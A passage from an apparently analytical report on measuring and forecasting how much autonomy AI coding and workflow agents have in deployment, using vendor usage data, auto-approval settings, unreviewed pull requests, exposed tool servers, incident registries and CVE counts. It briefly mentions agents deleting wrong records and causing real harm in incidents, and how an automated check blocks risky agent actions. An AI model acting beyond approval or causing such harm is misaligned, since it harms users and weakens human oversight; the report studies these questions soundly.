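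The longest turns grew steadily, without jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause, and that experienced users may also have come to trust the agent with harder tasks. The longest turns became somewhat shorter from mid-January. Anthropic tentatively attributes this to a change in the mix of sessions as the number of users doubled by mid-February, and to people returning from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work. The published series therefore has only one clear turning point, which is not enough to show whether disclosures usually change direction before turn length does.

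Turn length is also an imperfect measure of autonomy, because a faster model, or an agent that splits a job among several helpers, finishes the same unsupervised work in less time. From capability tests, the non-profit METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic concludes that people give its models less autonomy than the models could handle, but warns that METR's figure and turn length are not directly comparable. METR's figure is the time a person would need, while turn length is the time the agent ran.

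Turn length doesn't capture the autonomy of some newer agents. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that run indefinitely and decide how and when to act across many sessions. Such an agent could work for weeks in short bursts that no person started, and each burst would look like a brief turn.

### Who approves the actions

Approval settings are closer to the definition of deployed autonomy. In the February study, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approve about 20% of the time, while those with 750 sessions used it over 40% of the time.

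These figures compare users by experience, not by date, so the overall share of auto-approved sessions could fall over time even though experienced users auto-approve more. Suppose experienced users account for 60% of sessions and auto-approve 40% of theirs, while newcomers auto-approve 20% of theirs. The overall share is 32%. If the product becomes popular and newcomers' share of sessions rises to 80%, the overall share falls to 24%, although nobody has started supervising more closely.

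Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Counting only approvals would miss these interventions.

The default changed on 14 August 2026. Since then, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans start in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action and blocks risky ones. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, it goes back to manual approvals. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), most of the company's other Claude apps were due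 to follow in late October. Many people's agents therefore stopped asking for approval of each action on a date the vendor chose. The disclosure record would probably not show this, because a well-documented change of default is unlikely to receive a CVE.

The change also makes approval figures from before and after it not directly comparable. No person approves each step in auto mode, but this differs from full auto-approve because an automated check can block an action. Anyone extending the February figures past August will have to count auto mode and full auto-approve sessions separately.

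Anthropic released several other usage figures to support the change:

- Users approved 97% of requests for permission, but rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented to them.
- A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.
- In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

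The old default therefore overstated how closely people supervised the agent. People approved 97% of requests, so the prompts can rarely have changed what the agent did. That rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests were probably for routine commands. Anthropic had a reason to publish figures that made manual approval look weak. Even so, forecasters need figures like the growth rate for written rules, and few vendors have published one.

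### Decisions and tool calls

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures who made the decisions in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

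Claude took about 10 actions per user message. It took about 8 when users kept control of execution and about 16 when it made most of the planning decisions. Counting actions per message avoids the problem of model speed, but the study excludes non-interactive use, in which a program starts the agent and no user is present. Anthropic describes such use as a substantial share of activity, and it is probably the least supervised.

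The company also sampled 998,481 tool calls from agents that customers had built on its models. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending an email. Claude classified each call from its context. By these estimates, 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% had a person involved in some way, and 0.8% were irreversible. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

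Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, because Claude sometimes identified a person who was not there. For example, it can mistake a message that an agent is moderating for an instruction from the agent's user. The estimates can also be too low, because a customer's staff may review the results later, where Anthropic can't see them. Agents that make more calls carry more weight in the sample, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. Some of the riskiest calls appeared to be security tests. The 73% is a reasonable starting value for a series, but showing a trend would require a second measurement by the same method.

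### Larger tasks and parallel agents at OpenAI

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. They had a model estimate how long an experienced person would take to do what each user asked. The share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. For requests of an hour or more, the share rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

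The estimates come from a 0.1% sample of individual accounts whose owners let OpenAI train on their data. They also depend on how much people use Codex. If one request in a thousand is an eight-hour task, someone who sends 20 requests a month has a 2% chance of sending at least one, and someone who sends 300 has a 26% chance. Heavier use could therefore produce the same rise even if the typical request didn't change. That would require a fifteenfold increase in requests per user, so heavier use is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but the share of all requests would be a cleaner measure than the share of users.

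Parallel work is better evidence of autonomy than task size, because a user may approve every step of a large task but can't closely watch each of five agents running at once. Johnston and colleagues counted agents as parallel if their work overlapped for more than 30 seconds. In the week before 11 June 2026, 64% of individual users and 67% of users in outside organisations never ran two agents at once. Among OpenAI staff, only 11% never did, and 29% ran five or more in parallel at some point.

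Running time shows the same gap. On 11 June the median OpenAI employee's agents ran for a total of 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile the total was about 71 hours, equivalent to three agents running for 24 hours each. These totals exclude Codex turns run from batch scripts, so OpenAI's figures, like Anthropic's, omit some work that starts without a person.

OpenAI presents its employees' habits as a preview of how other firms will work, which makes those habits an alternative to vulnerability disclosures as a leading indicator. The indicator is uncertain because OpenAI's staff know the product unusually well, have no usage limits, and often work close to the systems it runs on. A law firm or hospital may never supervise its agents as lightly as OpenAI's staff do.

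A later release, OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, reports that Codex generated 64% of the text that business customers got from Codex and ChatGPT combined in June. The number of weekly Codex users at those companies had grown 108-fold in legal work and fivefold in engineering since February. These figures measure adoption and are little help in judging how closely people supervise Codex. Some Codex use is ordinary conversation, and about 40% of turns in the week before 11 June used no external tool.

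### Can outsiders check the providers' figures?

Providers decide what to measure and when to publish it. In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that a handful of companies hold most of this data. In a pilot, three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude's use, but Anthropic collected the data for them. Anthropic also proposes, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, regular public measurements of how well AI developers oversee the agents that work on the developers' own systems. These measurements would cover a small group of powerful agents that rarely appear in the CVE list.

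Analytics firms can also measure autonomy without depending on the provider. Claude Code can produce activity logs for the organisations that use it, and Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines such logs with GitHub data to measure how long the agent works between human inputs. If several firms published results using the same method, forecasters could check the vendors' own numbers against them, although the companies that buy such analytics may not be typical.

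### Pull requests merged without review

A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which takes effect when someone merges it. Many coding agents leave a mark on the pull requests they write, so anyone can count them. In a sample of 1,990 recent public pull requests, Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) found such a mark on 17.8%. Claude Code accounted for 16.9 of those percentage points.

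The research firm also checks whether a person other than the author reviewed the work before it was merged. It limits this sample to projects that belong to an organisation or have at least ten GitHub stars, because people often merge their own changes in small personal projects. An earlier snapshot, Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026), gives the rates for six agents:

| Agent | Merged pull requests with a human reviewer, 7 May to 5 June 2026 |
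|---|---|
| Cursor | 87.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 78.3% |
| Devin | 41.7% |
| OpenAI Codex | 38.7% |
| Jules | 37.5% |
| Claude Code | 33.3% |

Overall, 44.3% of 230 pull requests in that period had no human reviewer. From 30 July to 28 August, the share was 56% of 268. If both were simple random samples, chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large, and the true increase would probably be between 3 and 20 percentage points. But the mix of agents may have changed between the samples. Because the agents' rates differ so much, replacing a few Cursor pull requests with ones from Claude Code would raise the overall share.

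The samples also seem to give the six agents roughly equal weight, since the overall rate in May is close to the simple average of their rates. Claude Code writes most of the marked pull requests, so weighting the sample by volume would have brought the unreviewed share closer to Claude Code's own, about two-thirds.

A change with "no reviewer" may still have been checked by a person. Claude Code often works through the developer's own GitHub account, so a developer who reads every line and then merges the change counts as an author without a reviewer. Copilot's agent has its own account, so the developer who gave it the task can count as its reviewer. This difference may explain part of the gap between the two products. The measure also covers only the end of a task. A developer who approves each command and merges the result alone would count as having no reviewer, while an agent that runs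 all night would count as reviewed if a colleague checks its work in the morning.

Weekly totals are less reliable than sampled shares. Amplifying reports 1.9 million pull requests marked by Claude Code in one week of November, but only 4.2 million opened in its whole history, little more than two weeks' worth at that rate. Either the two counts use different definitions or one of them is wrong. The same edition describes Google's agent Jules as a fast riser, but its table shows nine pull requests in the latest week. The count for Copilot's agent fell by 99% in four weeks. A lost signal is a more likely cause than two products collapsing at once, and an earlier signal for Codex broke and had to be replaced. Forecasters should save each edition and use the sampled shares rather than the totals.

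### Which tools agents can reach

Scans and download counts measure privilege better than autonomy. In July 2026 Padilla found that 380 of 414 MCP servers on the public internet (91.8%) did not use OAuth, a common standard for controlling access. Some of the 380 used other credentials, so the share open to anyone was lower. Only one round counted servers that let a stranger use their tools without any credential, and it found 106 of 464 (23%). Across the 640 servers that Padilla confirmed, 687 tools offered command execution without authentication.

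Those tools show that some developers expose powerful functions with weak controls, but not whether the agents that use them ask a person first. The scan also misses servers that run on users' own computers, because those servers can't be reached from the internet. It can't yet measure growth either, because the number of confirmed servers rose from 140 to 464 in three days and fell to 296 three days later, far too quickly to reflect adoption.

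Stein's study of 177,436 MCP tools covers a longer period. It found that the share of tools that change something grew, and that general-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads. Servers with tools for making payments increased from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. This increase is early evidence that developers want agents to handle money, and measuring it doesn't depend on anyone finding a flaw.

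Only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers in the study had download figures. Downloads record installations rather than tool use, and the study assumes that each installation uses every tool on the server once. The downloads also exclude tools built into products such as Claude. For servers created before October 2025, Stein recorded the tools available on 1 October of that year. If a developer had added a file-editing tool that summer, the server's earlier downloads would count towards that tool too. The study could therefore overstate the early share of such tools and understate their growth.

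Stein cites a survey in which 68% of people deploying agents typically allowed them no more than ten steps before a person intervened. That limit is close to Claude Code's average of ten actions per message, but the two figures come from different kinds of agent.

### What products are designed to do

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, compared 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. They recorded 45 facts about each from public documents and correspondence with developers, and rated autonomy on the five-level scale that runs from operator to observer. Most products span several levels:

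| Type of agent | Number in the index | Typical autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | Levels 1 to 3, higher in some modes |
| Browser agents | 5 | Levels 4 to 5 |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | Levels 1 to 2 while someone designs the workflow, often 3 to 5 once it runs |

The setting matters in business products because even a workflow that a person planned in detail can later start with nobody present, when a new email arrives or a record changes. HubSpot's agents ask for approval by default, but those that start automatically can work in the background without it.

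The index permits a rough test of whether more autonomous products have more known problems. Staufer and colleagues found security incidents or reported concerns for eight of the 30 agents, including two of the five browser agents (40%) and six of the other 25 (24%). The difference is in the expected direction, but it would reverse if one fewer browser agent had a known problem. Browser agents also read untrusted web pages, so autonomy may not be the reason for the difference. Only 18 of the 30 products had a bug bounty or a programme for receiving vulnerability reports, so some may have no known problems because researchers had nowhere to send their findings.

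The researchers did not test the agents, and only four agents' developers gave substantive comments on their entries. The index describes what a product allows, not the settings people choose. Its inclusion criteria also changed considerably from the 2024 edition, so the two editions do not form a time series.

Reading an agent's code could fill part of the gap. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes examining the code that coordinates an agent and scoring it on impact, meaning what the agent can affect, and on built-in oversight. The paper demonstrates the approach on AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building agents, and on selected applications. Because the agent doesn't have to run, this approach saves money and avoids the risk of letting it act.

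The method would suit open-source agents particularly well, because researchers could score every past release and see when a developer removed an approval step or added a powerful tool. They would then have a dated history of designed autonomy without waiting for anyone to find a flaw. The method can't cover products whose code is secret, and it wouldn't detect when a user switches off an approval step.

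### Attacks and accidents

Lists of exploited flaws record attacks on software that people were using. VulnCheck logged 495 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, of which 28, or about 6%, were in AI systems. The Next Web describes one case in which attackers combined two flaws in LangFlow, a tool for building AI workflows, and stole credentials that were probably for AI services. Those credentials are direct evidence of the software's privileges, which vulnerability notices often omit. Neither flaw was in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws, so a count from that source would have missed the attack.

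Accidents caused by agents are more direct evidence of autonomy than exploited flaws are. An agent that deletes the wrong records has usually done so without effective approval. An exploited flaw shows that attackers found a target worth the effort, but the target may have been supervised. Some companies now publish accidents voluntarily, as in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), and public databases collect others from news stories and individual reports.

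The number of incidents depends on more than autonomy:

expected incidents = unsupervised actions × chance of harm per action × chance that someone reports it

If unsupervised actions triple while the chance that each one causes harm falls by two-thirds, the number of incidents stays the same. Agents could be becoming both more autonomous and more reliable. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People may give an agent more freedom because it makes fewer mistakes, so incidents could fall as autonomy grows.

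Mandatory reports would help with the last factor, since companies would not be free to leave out embarrassing cases. The reports would still exclude harm below the legal threshold, and forecasters could not use them if regulators kept them confidential. A change in the threshold would also create a false trend, as a change in the CVE rules would.

### How the measures compare

The delays below run from the activity to its publication, except where the table gives another starting point.

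| Measure | What it measures | Delay | Coverage | Independence from vendors | Ease of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider usage records | Turn length, approvals, task size, parallel agents | Days to about two months | One provider's users, often without automated use | Low | Easy, since the provider chooses the measure and the date |
| Agent-marked pull requests | Published code and human review | A day for counts, up to three months for review | Public GitHub projects | High, if agents leave a mark | Easy, since vendors and users can remove the mark |
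| Scans of MCP servers | Exposed tools and missing access controls | Days to weeks | Servers on the public internet | High | Moderate, since operators can block scans |
| Tool downloads | Kinds of tool that developers install | Weeks | Public tools with download figures | High | Easy, since programs can repeat downloads |
| AI Agent Index | Designed autonomy and documented controls | About two months | 30 prominent agents | Moderate, since vendors write most of the documents | Moderate |
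| Code inspection | Impact and oversight built into an agent | Short, once the code is public | Agents with available code | High | Hard to fake, but settings can override the code |
| Exploited flaws | Attacks on software in use | Median of 80 days after the CVE | Few AI products | High | Hard |
| Incident reports | Harm and unintended actions | Varies widely | Cases that someone notices and reports | Low if voluntary, higher if mandatory | Easy to withhold if voluntary |
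| Vulnerability disclosures | Flaws, and some of the access behind them | One to six months after the private report, in the Claude Code and Git server cases | Many vendors, but few private or hosted agents | Moderate, since outsiders find flaws but vendors often publish them | Moderate, through false or withheld reports |

Usage records are the best measure of autonomy because only they show whether people approve agents' actions and how long agents work on their own. But they come from a few companies, which can change the product, the definition of the measure or the publication schedule at any time. Anthropic measures the length of a turn and OpenAI measures how long a task would take a human, so a forecaster can't add the two together or tell whose users give their agents more freedom.

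The evidence behind disclosures is easier to access. Anyone can read a notice, check the affected versions and disagree with its classification, but nobody outside Anthropic can reread the conversations behind its 73% figure. A researcher can also start the disclosure process even if the vendor doesn't want to publish anything, as Cyata did when it persisted with its report on the Git server.

Each record on the CVE list also has a publication time, so a researcher can reconstruct much of what a forecaster could have known on a particular day, provided that someone has saved the later edits. The approval figures from Claude Code come from two releases, six months apart, that use different definitions. Most other agents have no such figures.

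The main advantage of disclosures is that they allow comparison across companies. One identifier system covers Claude Code, Microsoft's Copilot and OpenClaw, though their makers use it unevenly. Researchers can code each notice for which tools the agent had and whether the flaw bypassed an approval step. No published usage data puts those three products on a common scale.

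## What could disclosure data add to forecasts of agent deployment?

No published study appears to have tested whether disclosures of agent flaws rise before deployed autonomy does. A test would need a count of flaws and a measure of autonomy for the same products over the same months, but vendors have released few measures of autonomy. The closest work is a catalogue of public incidents and flaws that also records how independently each agent acted.

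### A registry that records autonomy

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. They include accidents, attacks, researchers' demonstrations and flaws that someone reported to a vendor. In 336 of them, a generative AI agent took the action that mattered. The registry gives each of these a level of autonomy, based on what the agent did in the event and not on how its maker advertises it:

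| Autonomy in the event | Records | Flaws reported to vendors | Events with real harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 57 (69%) | 7 (8%) |
| Copilot that needs approval | 25 | 13 (52%) | 2 (8%) |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 74 (44%) | 40 (24%) |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 20 (34%) | 32 (54%) |

Kumar and colleagues warn against concluding from the last column that autonomy leads to harm. Accidents and real attacks nearly always involve harm, while reported flaws almost never do, and the fully autonomous group contains more accidents and attacks. When the researchers used the full catalogue and gave every autonomy level the same mix of event types, the shares with harm were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no clear trend.

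The middle column, which is more relevant to disclosures, shows that reported flaws make up about two-thirds of the records for assistants but only a third of those for fully autonomous agents. Unsupervised agents may be harder for researchers to inspect, or researchers may inspect all agents equally and the autonomous ones may have more accidents. The registry data can't be used to distinguish these explanations because nobody knows how many agents were in use at each level. The registry also has no usable data on privilege, since tool access is "unknown" in all 487 records. And 75 of the 336 records come first from a single researcher's website, so one person's interests could affect the whole table.

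### Why two rising series prove little

Monthly disclosures would probably correlate strongly with a monthly measure of autonomy even if the two were unrelated. From January to October 2026, the monthly total of all CVEs in Epoch AI's data has a correlation of 0.96 with the number of the month (1 for January, 10 for October). Anything else that grew steadily over those months would correlate with the CVE totals just as strongly.

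Series that wander without a steady trend cause the same problem. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, simulated pairs of unrelated 50-point random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. A standard test at the 5% level should have found a relationship in about 5 of 100 pairs, but it found relationships in 76. With five unrelated series as explanations instead of one, it wrongly found a relationship 96 times in 100.

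The test assumes that each point is independent evidence. In a random walk, each month's value is mostly the previous month's value, so 50 points contain much less information than they appear to. Short series have the same problem. For two unrelated series of 20 points, each with a correlation of 0.9 between one value and the next, Granger and Newbold give an expected R² of 0.47, which means that one series would, on average, appear to explain almost half of the variation in the other.

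They recommend also running the analysis on the changes from each month to the next. In their simulations, this cut false findings from 76 to 8 in 100. They also cite a study of British consumption from 1947 to 1962, in which R², adjusted for the number of explanatory variables, was 0.99 for levels but −0.03 for changes. Because disclosures can quadruple in a year, percentage changes would make more sense than absolute ones. The analysis would then test whether an unusually large jump in disclosures tends to come before an unusually large jump in autonomy.

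### The Granger test and its appetite for data

Clive Granger had already proposed a way to test for such a lead. The researcher fits two equations to the differenced data:

autonomy change = a + b × last month's autonomy change

autonomy change = a + b × last month's autonomy change + c × last month's disclosure change

If the second equation has significantly smaller errors, past disclosures help predict autonomy better than autonomy's own history alone. Disclosures are then often said to "Granger-cause" autonomy, but the test establishes only prediction. A product launch could raise both, with disclosures reacting first, and disclosures would still be useful for forecasting as long as the order stayed the same. The researcher should also test whether past autonomy predicts disclosures, because disclosures that mostly follow autonomy would be a lagging indicator.

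With about 20 monthly points, the test would miss most real effects. The usual statistic for a correlation r between n pairs of values is:

t = r × √(n − 2) ÷ √(1 − r²)

With 20 pairs, a correlation must exceed about 0.44 to be significant at the 5% level (t above about 2.10). Differencing and lags reduce the number of pairs, which raises this threshold. Twenty months of data give 19 monthly changes. A one-month lag leaves 18 pairs and a threshold of 0.47, while a six-month lag leaves 13 pairs and a threshold of 0.55.

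If the true correlation were 0.3, a respectable value for a leading indicator, a test on 20 pairs would detect it only about a quarter of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 85 pairs, or seven years of monthly data. Trying six lags in each direction would mean running 12 tests. If those tests were independent, the chance that at least one would be significant by luck would be nearly one in two.

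Even 20 months of data is more than anyone has published. Anthropic's figures for turn length in Claude Code cover about five months, and Stein's download data for MCP tools cover 16. Switching to weekly data would help less than it seems, because many CVEs appear in batches and each week's autonomy figure would differ little from the previous week's.

### Comparing products instead

Rather than wait for more data to accumulate, researchers could find 85 agents to compare now. They could test whether products with more access-related flaws in one half-year gained more autonomy in the next. Anything that affects all products equally, such as a better bug-finding model, would also not distort the comparison.

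*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) uses this kind of design for another question, comparing CVEs at the Project Glasswing companies, which had early access to Mythos Preview, with CVEs at other companies. The study labels some types of flaw "AI-exposed", meaning roughly that AI systems are good at finding them. These types account for 36.3% of the CVEs at Glasswing companies but only 19.8% at the 26 non-Chinese comparison companies, so better AI tools would affect the two groups differently even if both had the same access. Anyone comparing agents would need to check for similar differences first.

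For agents, the basic equation could be:

later change in autonomy = a + b × access flaws + c × other flaws + d × users + e × earlier change in autonomy

"Access flaws" involve a powerful tool, a credential or a skipped approval, and are coded by hand from each notice. "Other flaws" are ordinary bugs in the same product, such as crashes. Including them is an easy way to allow for search effort, since a product that people suddenly examine more closely should show more flaws of both kinds. A clearly positive b, with everything else in the equation, would support the indicator.

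Autonomy is hard to measure because few vendors release usage records, which would be the ideal source. Many products do have public release notes and code, which give the exact date a vendor removed an approval step or changed a default, as Anthropic did for Claude Code on 14 August 2026. A study based on these sources would test whether disclosures predict the autonomy vendors design into their products. For a smaller group of coding agents, researchers could then check that designed autonomy against how often people review the agents' code.

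The sample would have to be large. With only the 30 products in the AI Agent Index, a correlation would need to exceed 0.36 to be significant, and products that share a vendor or framework are not independent cases. Four half-years of data on those products would also provide fewer than 120 independent observations. The researchers should fix the product list, the coding rules and the six-month gap before looking at the results, because changing any of them afterwards would give them another chance to find a pattern by accident.

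To measure how long a vendor knew about a flaw, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* counts from the day the vendor reserved the CVE number, and treats the result as a lower bound. A study of early warning has to use the publication date instead.

### What one disclosure is worth

A forecaster who can't wait for such a study can still work out how strong a piece of evidence would have to be. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a forecast after a signal appears:

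new probability = (p × chance of signal if true) ÷ (p × chance of signal if true + (1 − p) × chance of signal if false)

Here p is the probability before the signal. For example, p might be 40% for the forecast that, within a year, a large shopping service will let agents pay without asking the customer each time. All figures in this example are invented.

The first signal is a rise in the number of agent flaws. The probability of such a rise is, say, 0.6 if agents are about to gain this freedom. It is nearly as high if they are not, say 0.5, because AI tools are finding more flaws in everything. The new probability that agents are about to gain this freedom is therefore 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.30), or 44%. The second signal is the first published flaw in an agent that makes payments. This is less likely than the first signal in both cases, with a probability of perhaps 0.3 if agents are about to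 gain this freedom and 0.1 if they are not. But because it is three times as likely in the first case, it raises the new probability further, to 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.06), or 67%.

| Invented signal | Chance if the forecast is true | Chance if it is false | Probability if the signal appears | Probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More agent flaws than last year | 0.6 | 0.5 | 44% | 35% |
| First flaw in an agent that pays | 0.3 | 0.1 | 67% | 34% |

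The important number is the ratio between the two chances, which is 1.2 for the first signal and 3 for the second. The second signal would be more useful overall, even though it would appear in only 18% of such cases. Forecasters often measure error by the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Averaged over all cases, including those where no signal appears, the first signal would reduce this error by about 1% and the second by 6.5%.

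The first flaw of a new kind could have the higher ratio, because better searching increases the number of flaws found in existing products, but nobody can find a flaw in a payment agent until someone has built the agent. The notice also gives some information about how the agent works, for example whether it could pay without confirmation by default.

However, a forecaster may already know all this. Stein's figures showed payment tools multiplying, and a large company would publicize a payment agent widely. Once the forecaster has raised the probability because of the launch, a disclosed flaw adds only the information that someone examined the product and the vendor published the result. The ratio might then fall from 3 to about 1.2, no better than for a rise in volume. A first flaw is most useful for products launched with little publicity, such as business software whose release notes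 few outsiders read.

A disclosure can also arrive late, as the CVEs for Anthropic's Git server did. A serious flaw in a payment agent could lead its maker to bring back confirmations, which would push the ratio below 1 for a forecast about the next few months.

Nobody has estimated these ratios from real cases, but it could be done. A researcher could list the kinds of access that agents have gained since 2024, such as browsers, calendars, code repositories and payments, and record when the first flaw in each appeared and when a mass-market product offered the same access. The list would have to include kinds of access that never caught on, because they show how often a signal appears when the forecast is false. Someone who watches 20 categories should also expect to see a first flaw in one of them fairly often.

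Counting related flaws as separate evidence would be a much bigger mistake than choosing the wrong likelihood ratio. Thirteen OpenClaw advisories are about a single identity error, which came from one design decision. If a forecaster gave each advisory a ratio of 1.2 and multiplied the ratios, the probability would rise from 40% to 88%.

### FIRST's forecast for 2026

Security teams already forecast disclosures, mostly to plan their own work. In February 2026, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST, 2026) published a median forecast of 59,427 CVEs for the year, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673.

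The interval replaced a narrower one that the 2025 count nearly exceeded. According to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026), that count was 49,972, right at the top of FIRST's earlier range. The new method lets the interval extend further up than down, because the count is more likely to rise than fall. The bounds are almost exactly half and double the median. Éireann Leverett, who leads the forecasting team, told Computer Weekly that the count had a 10% chance of exceeding 118,000, although a 90% interval with equal tails would leave only a 5% chance above that figure.

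*CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) projected 65,632 CVEs for the year, using data up to 30 April. Gamblin and Leverett's June update for FIRST projected roughly 66,000, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). Epoch AI's monthly figures put the total at 71,837 by the end of September, so it passed the June projection with more than three months of the year left.

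The projection came from exponential smoothing, a method that averages past values and gives the most weight to recent ones. In its simplest form:

new average = α × latest count + (1 − α) × previous average

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the average reacts. Versions of the method can add a trend and seasonal patterns, but all of them extend what the series has been doing. Gamblin fitted the model to daily counts since January 2020 and stated plainly that it assumed current conditions would continue. They did not:

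| Month in 2026 | Gamblin's projection | Epoch AI's count |
|---|---|---|
| May | 5,326 | 6,824 |
| June | 5,498 | 7,815 |
| July | 5,761 | 9,757 |
| August | 5,499 | 12,252 |
| September | 5,736 | 14,924 |
| October | 5,784 | 17,004 |

Gamblin's explanation of the early rise was reasonable. GitHub had issued 4,313 CVEs in four months, compared with 785 a year before, partly by assigning numbers to old advisories that had none. The main risk he named was that this backlog would run out, making the total lower than projected. He also correctly wrote that AI-assisted searching would probably become important in the second half of the year, but the model did not include it, and the projection had no interval to show how much it might change the total.

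The size of the early surprise also depended on the baseline. Gamblin found CVEs running 46% above a February forecast of 43,757, but the median FIRST had published was 59,427. The 20,293 CVEs of the first four months were only about 2% above an even four-month share of that median, so a reader of the February release would have thought the forecast was going well just before it went badly wrong.

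The wide February interval has held up better, but the CVE total may soon exceed it. Epoch AI had counted 100,928 CVEs by 21 November, and at November's pace the total would pass the interval's upper bound of 117,673 around 20 December.

A forecaster of agent autonomy would use disclosures as an input without having to predict them. The lesson still applies, because a formula fitted before April 2026 would have led forecasters to misinterpret the later surge in CVEs. Agent counts are also far more volatile than total CVE counts, since a single product can double them, so any model that estimates autonomy from agent flaws needs an interval at least as wide as FIRST's.

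### Google Flu Trends

A disclosure count would be a proxy, something people measure because what they want to know is slow or hard to observe. Google built a well-known proxy for influenza. Its engineers compared the 50 million most common US search queries with official figures for doctor visits from 2003 to 2007 and kept the 45 that matched best. From November 2008, Google Flu Trends published estimates with a delay of about a day, while the official figures took one to two weeks.

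*Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) checked Google Flu Trends over ten flu seasons. Flu Trends almost completely missed the first wave of the pandemic that a new flu strain caused out of season in spring 2009, picking up 3% of the extra illness in the official US data. Google revised the model that autumn, but in the winter of 2012–13 the revised version overstated the extra illness by a factor of 2.7.

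| Match with official US figures (R²) | Years used to build the model | Live use |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Revised model | 0.94 | 0.73 |

The match was good in the years that Google used to build each model and worse afterwards. For New York, the original model's R² fell from 0.89 to 0.03. In the winter of 2012–13, the revised model's estimates for the country were too high by a factor of 2.7, but its R² was still 0.90. The estimates rose and fell at about the right times, so a researcher who checked only the correlation would have missed the error.

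Google's revised model also produced a false lead that winter. It crossed its epidemic threshold eight weeks before the official data did, probably because its estimates were too high throughout, and then peaked three weeks late. Disclosures could appear to lead autonomy for the same reason, if a burst of searching for vulnerabilities pushed them over some threshold before people changed how they use agents.

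Olson and colleagues suggest that people's search habits had changed, and that the later epidemics differed from earlier ones in timing, place and the ages of those affected. A later study, *United States Influenza Search Patterns Since the Emergence of COVID-19*, found that the link between flu searches and flu-like illness weakened in 2020–21, while the link between searches and media coverage of flu stayed strong. OpenClaw's advisories arrived after the project became famous, which suggests that security researchers can also respond to publicity.

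Official flu figures arrived every week or two, which exposed Flu Trends' errors and let Google refit the model. A disclosure index would lack that protection because usage data on agents appears only every few months and its definitions change. A bad index could therefore mislead forecasters for a year before anyone noticed.

### Questions that would settle something

Several forecasting sites already have questions about agents, but most concern adoption or the AI companies. State of AI Report's *Will AI Agents Do Your Shopping?* sets out a prediction that a major retailer will report more than 5% of its online sales from agentic checkout, in which the agent completes the purchase. It distinguishes these sales from those that AI only influenced, which Salesforce put at about 20% of global online sales in the 2025 holiday season. The distinction is a good one because it depends on who took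 the final step, although a customer might still have confirmed each order.

Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?* measures only adoption, since an hour with a closely supervised chatbot counts the same as an hour with an independent agent. Manifold's *Autonomous AI-Led Training Runs at Frontier Labs by 2028* (2026) comes closer to measuring autonomy. It depends on whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind publicly states that an agent started and managed a training run costing over $10 million, and it lists the kinds of document that would count. But it covers only these companies' own research, and they could use agents this way without disclosing it. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Meta, or Alphabet CEO pledge AI autonomy limits before 2027?*, with a 10% forecast, is about promises rather than how autonomous agents are in practice.

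Disclosures would also add little to some forecasts because they are already close to certain. The related questions listed on Metaculus' *Will AI successfully act on the instruction, “Go make $1 million…”* (2024) include a 95% forecast that an AI shopping agent will achieve significant commercial deployment by the end of 2026. Even a signal with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise that only to 98%.

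Three new questions, to open in January 2027, would come closer to deployed autonomy:

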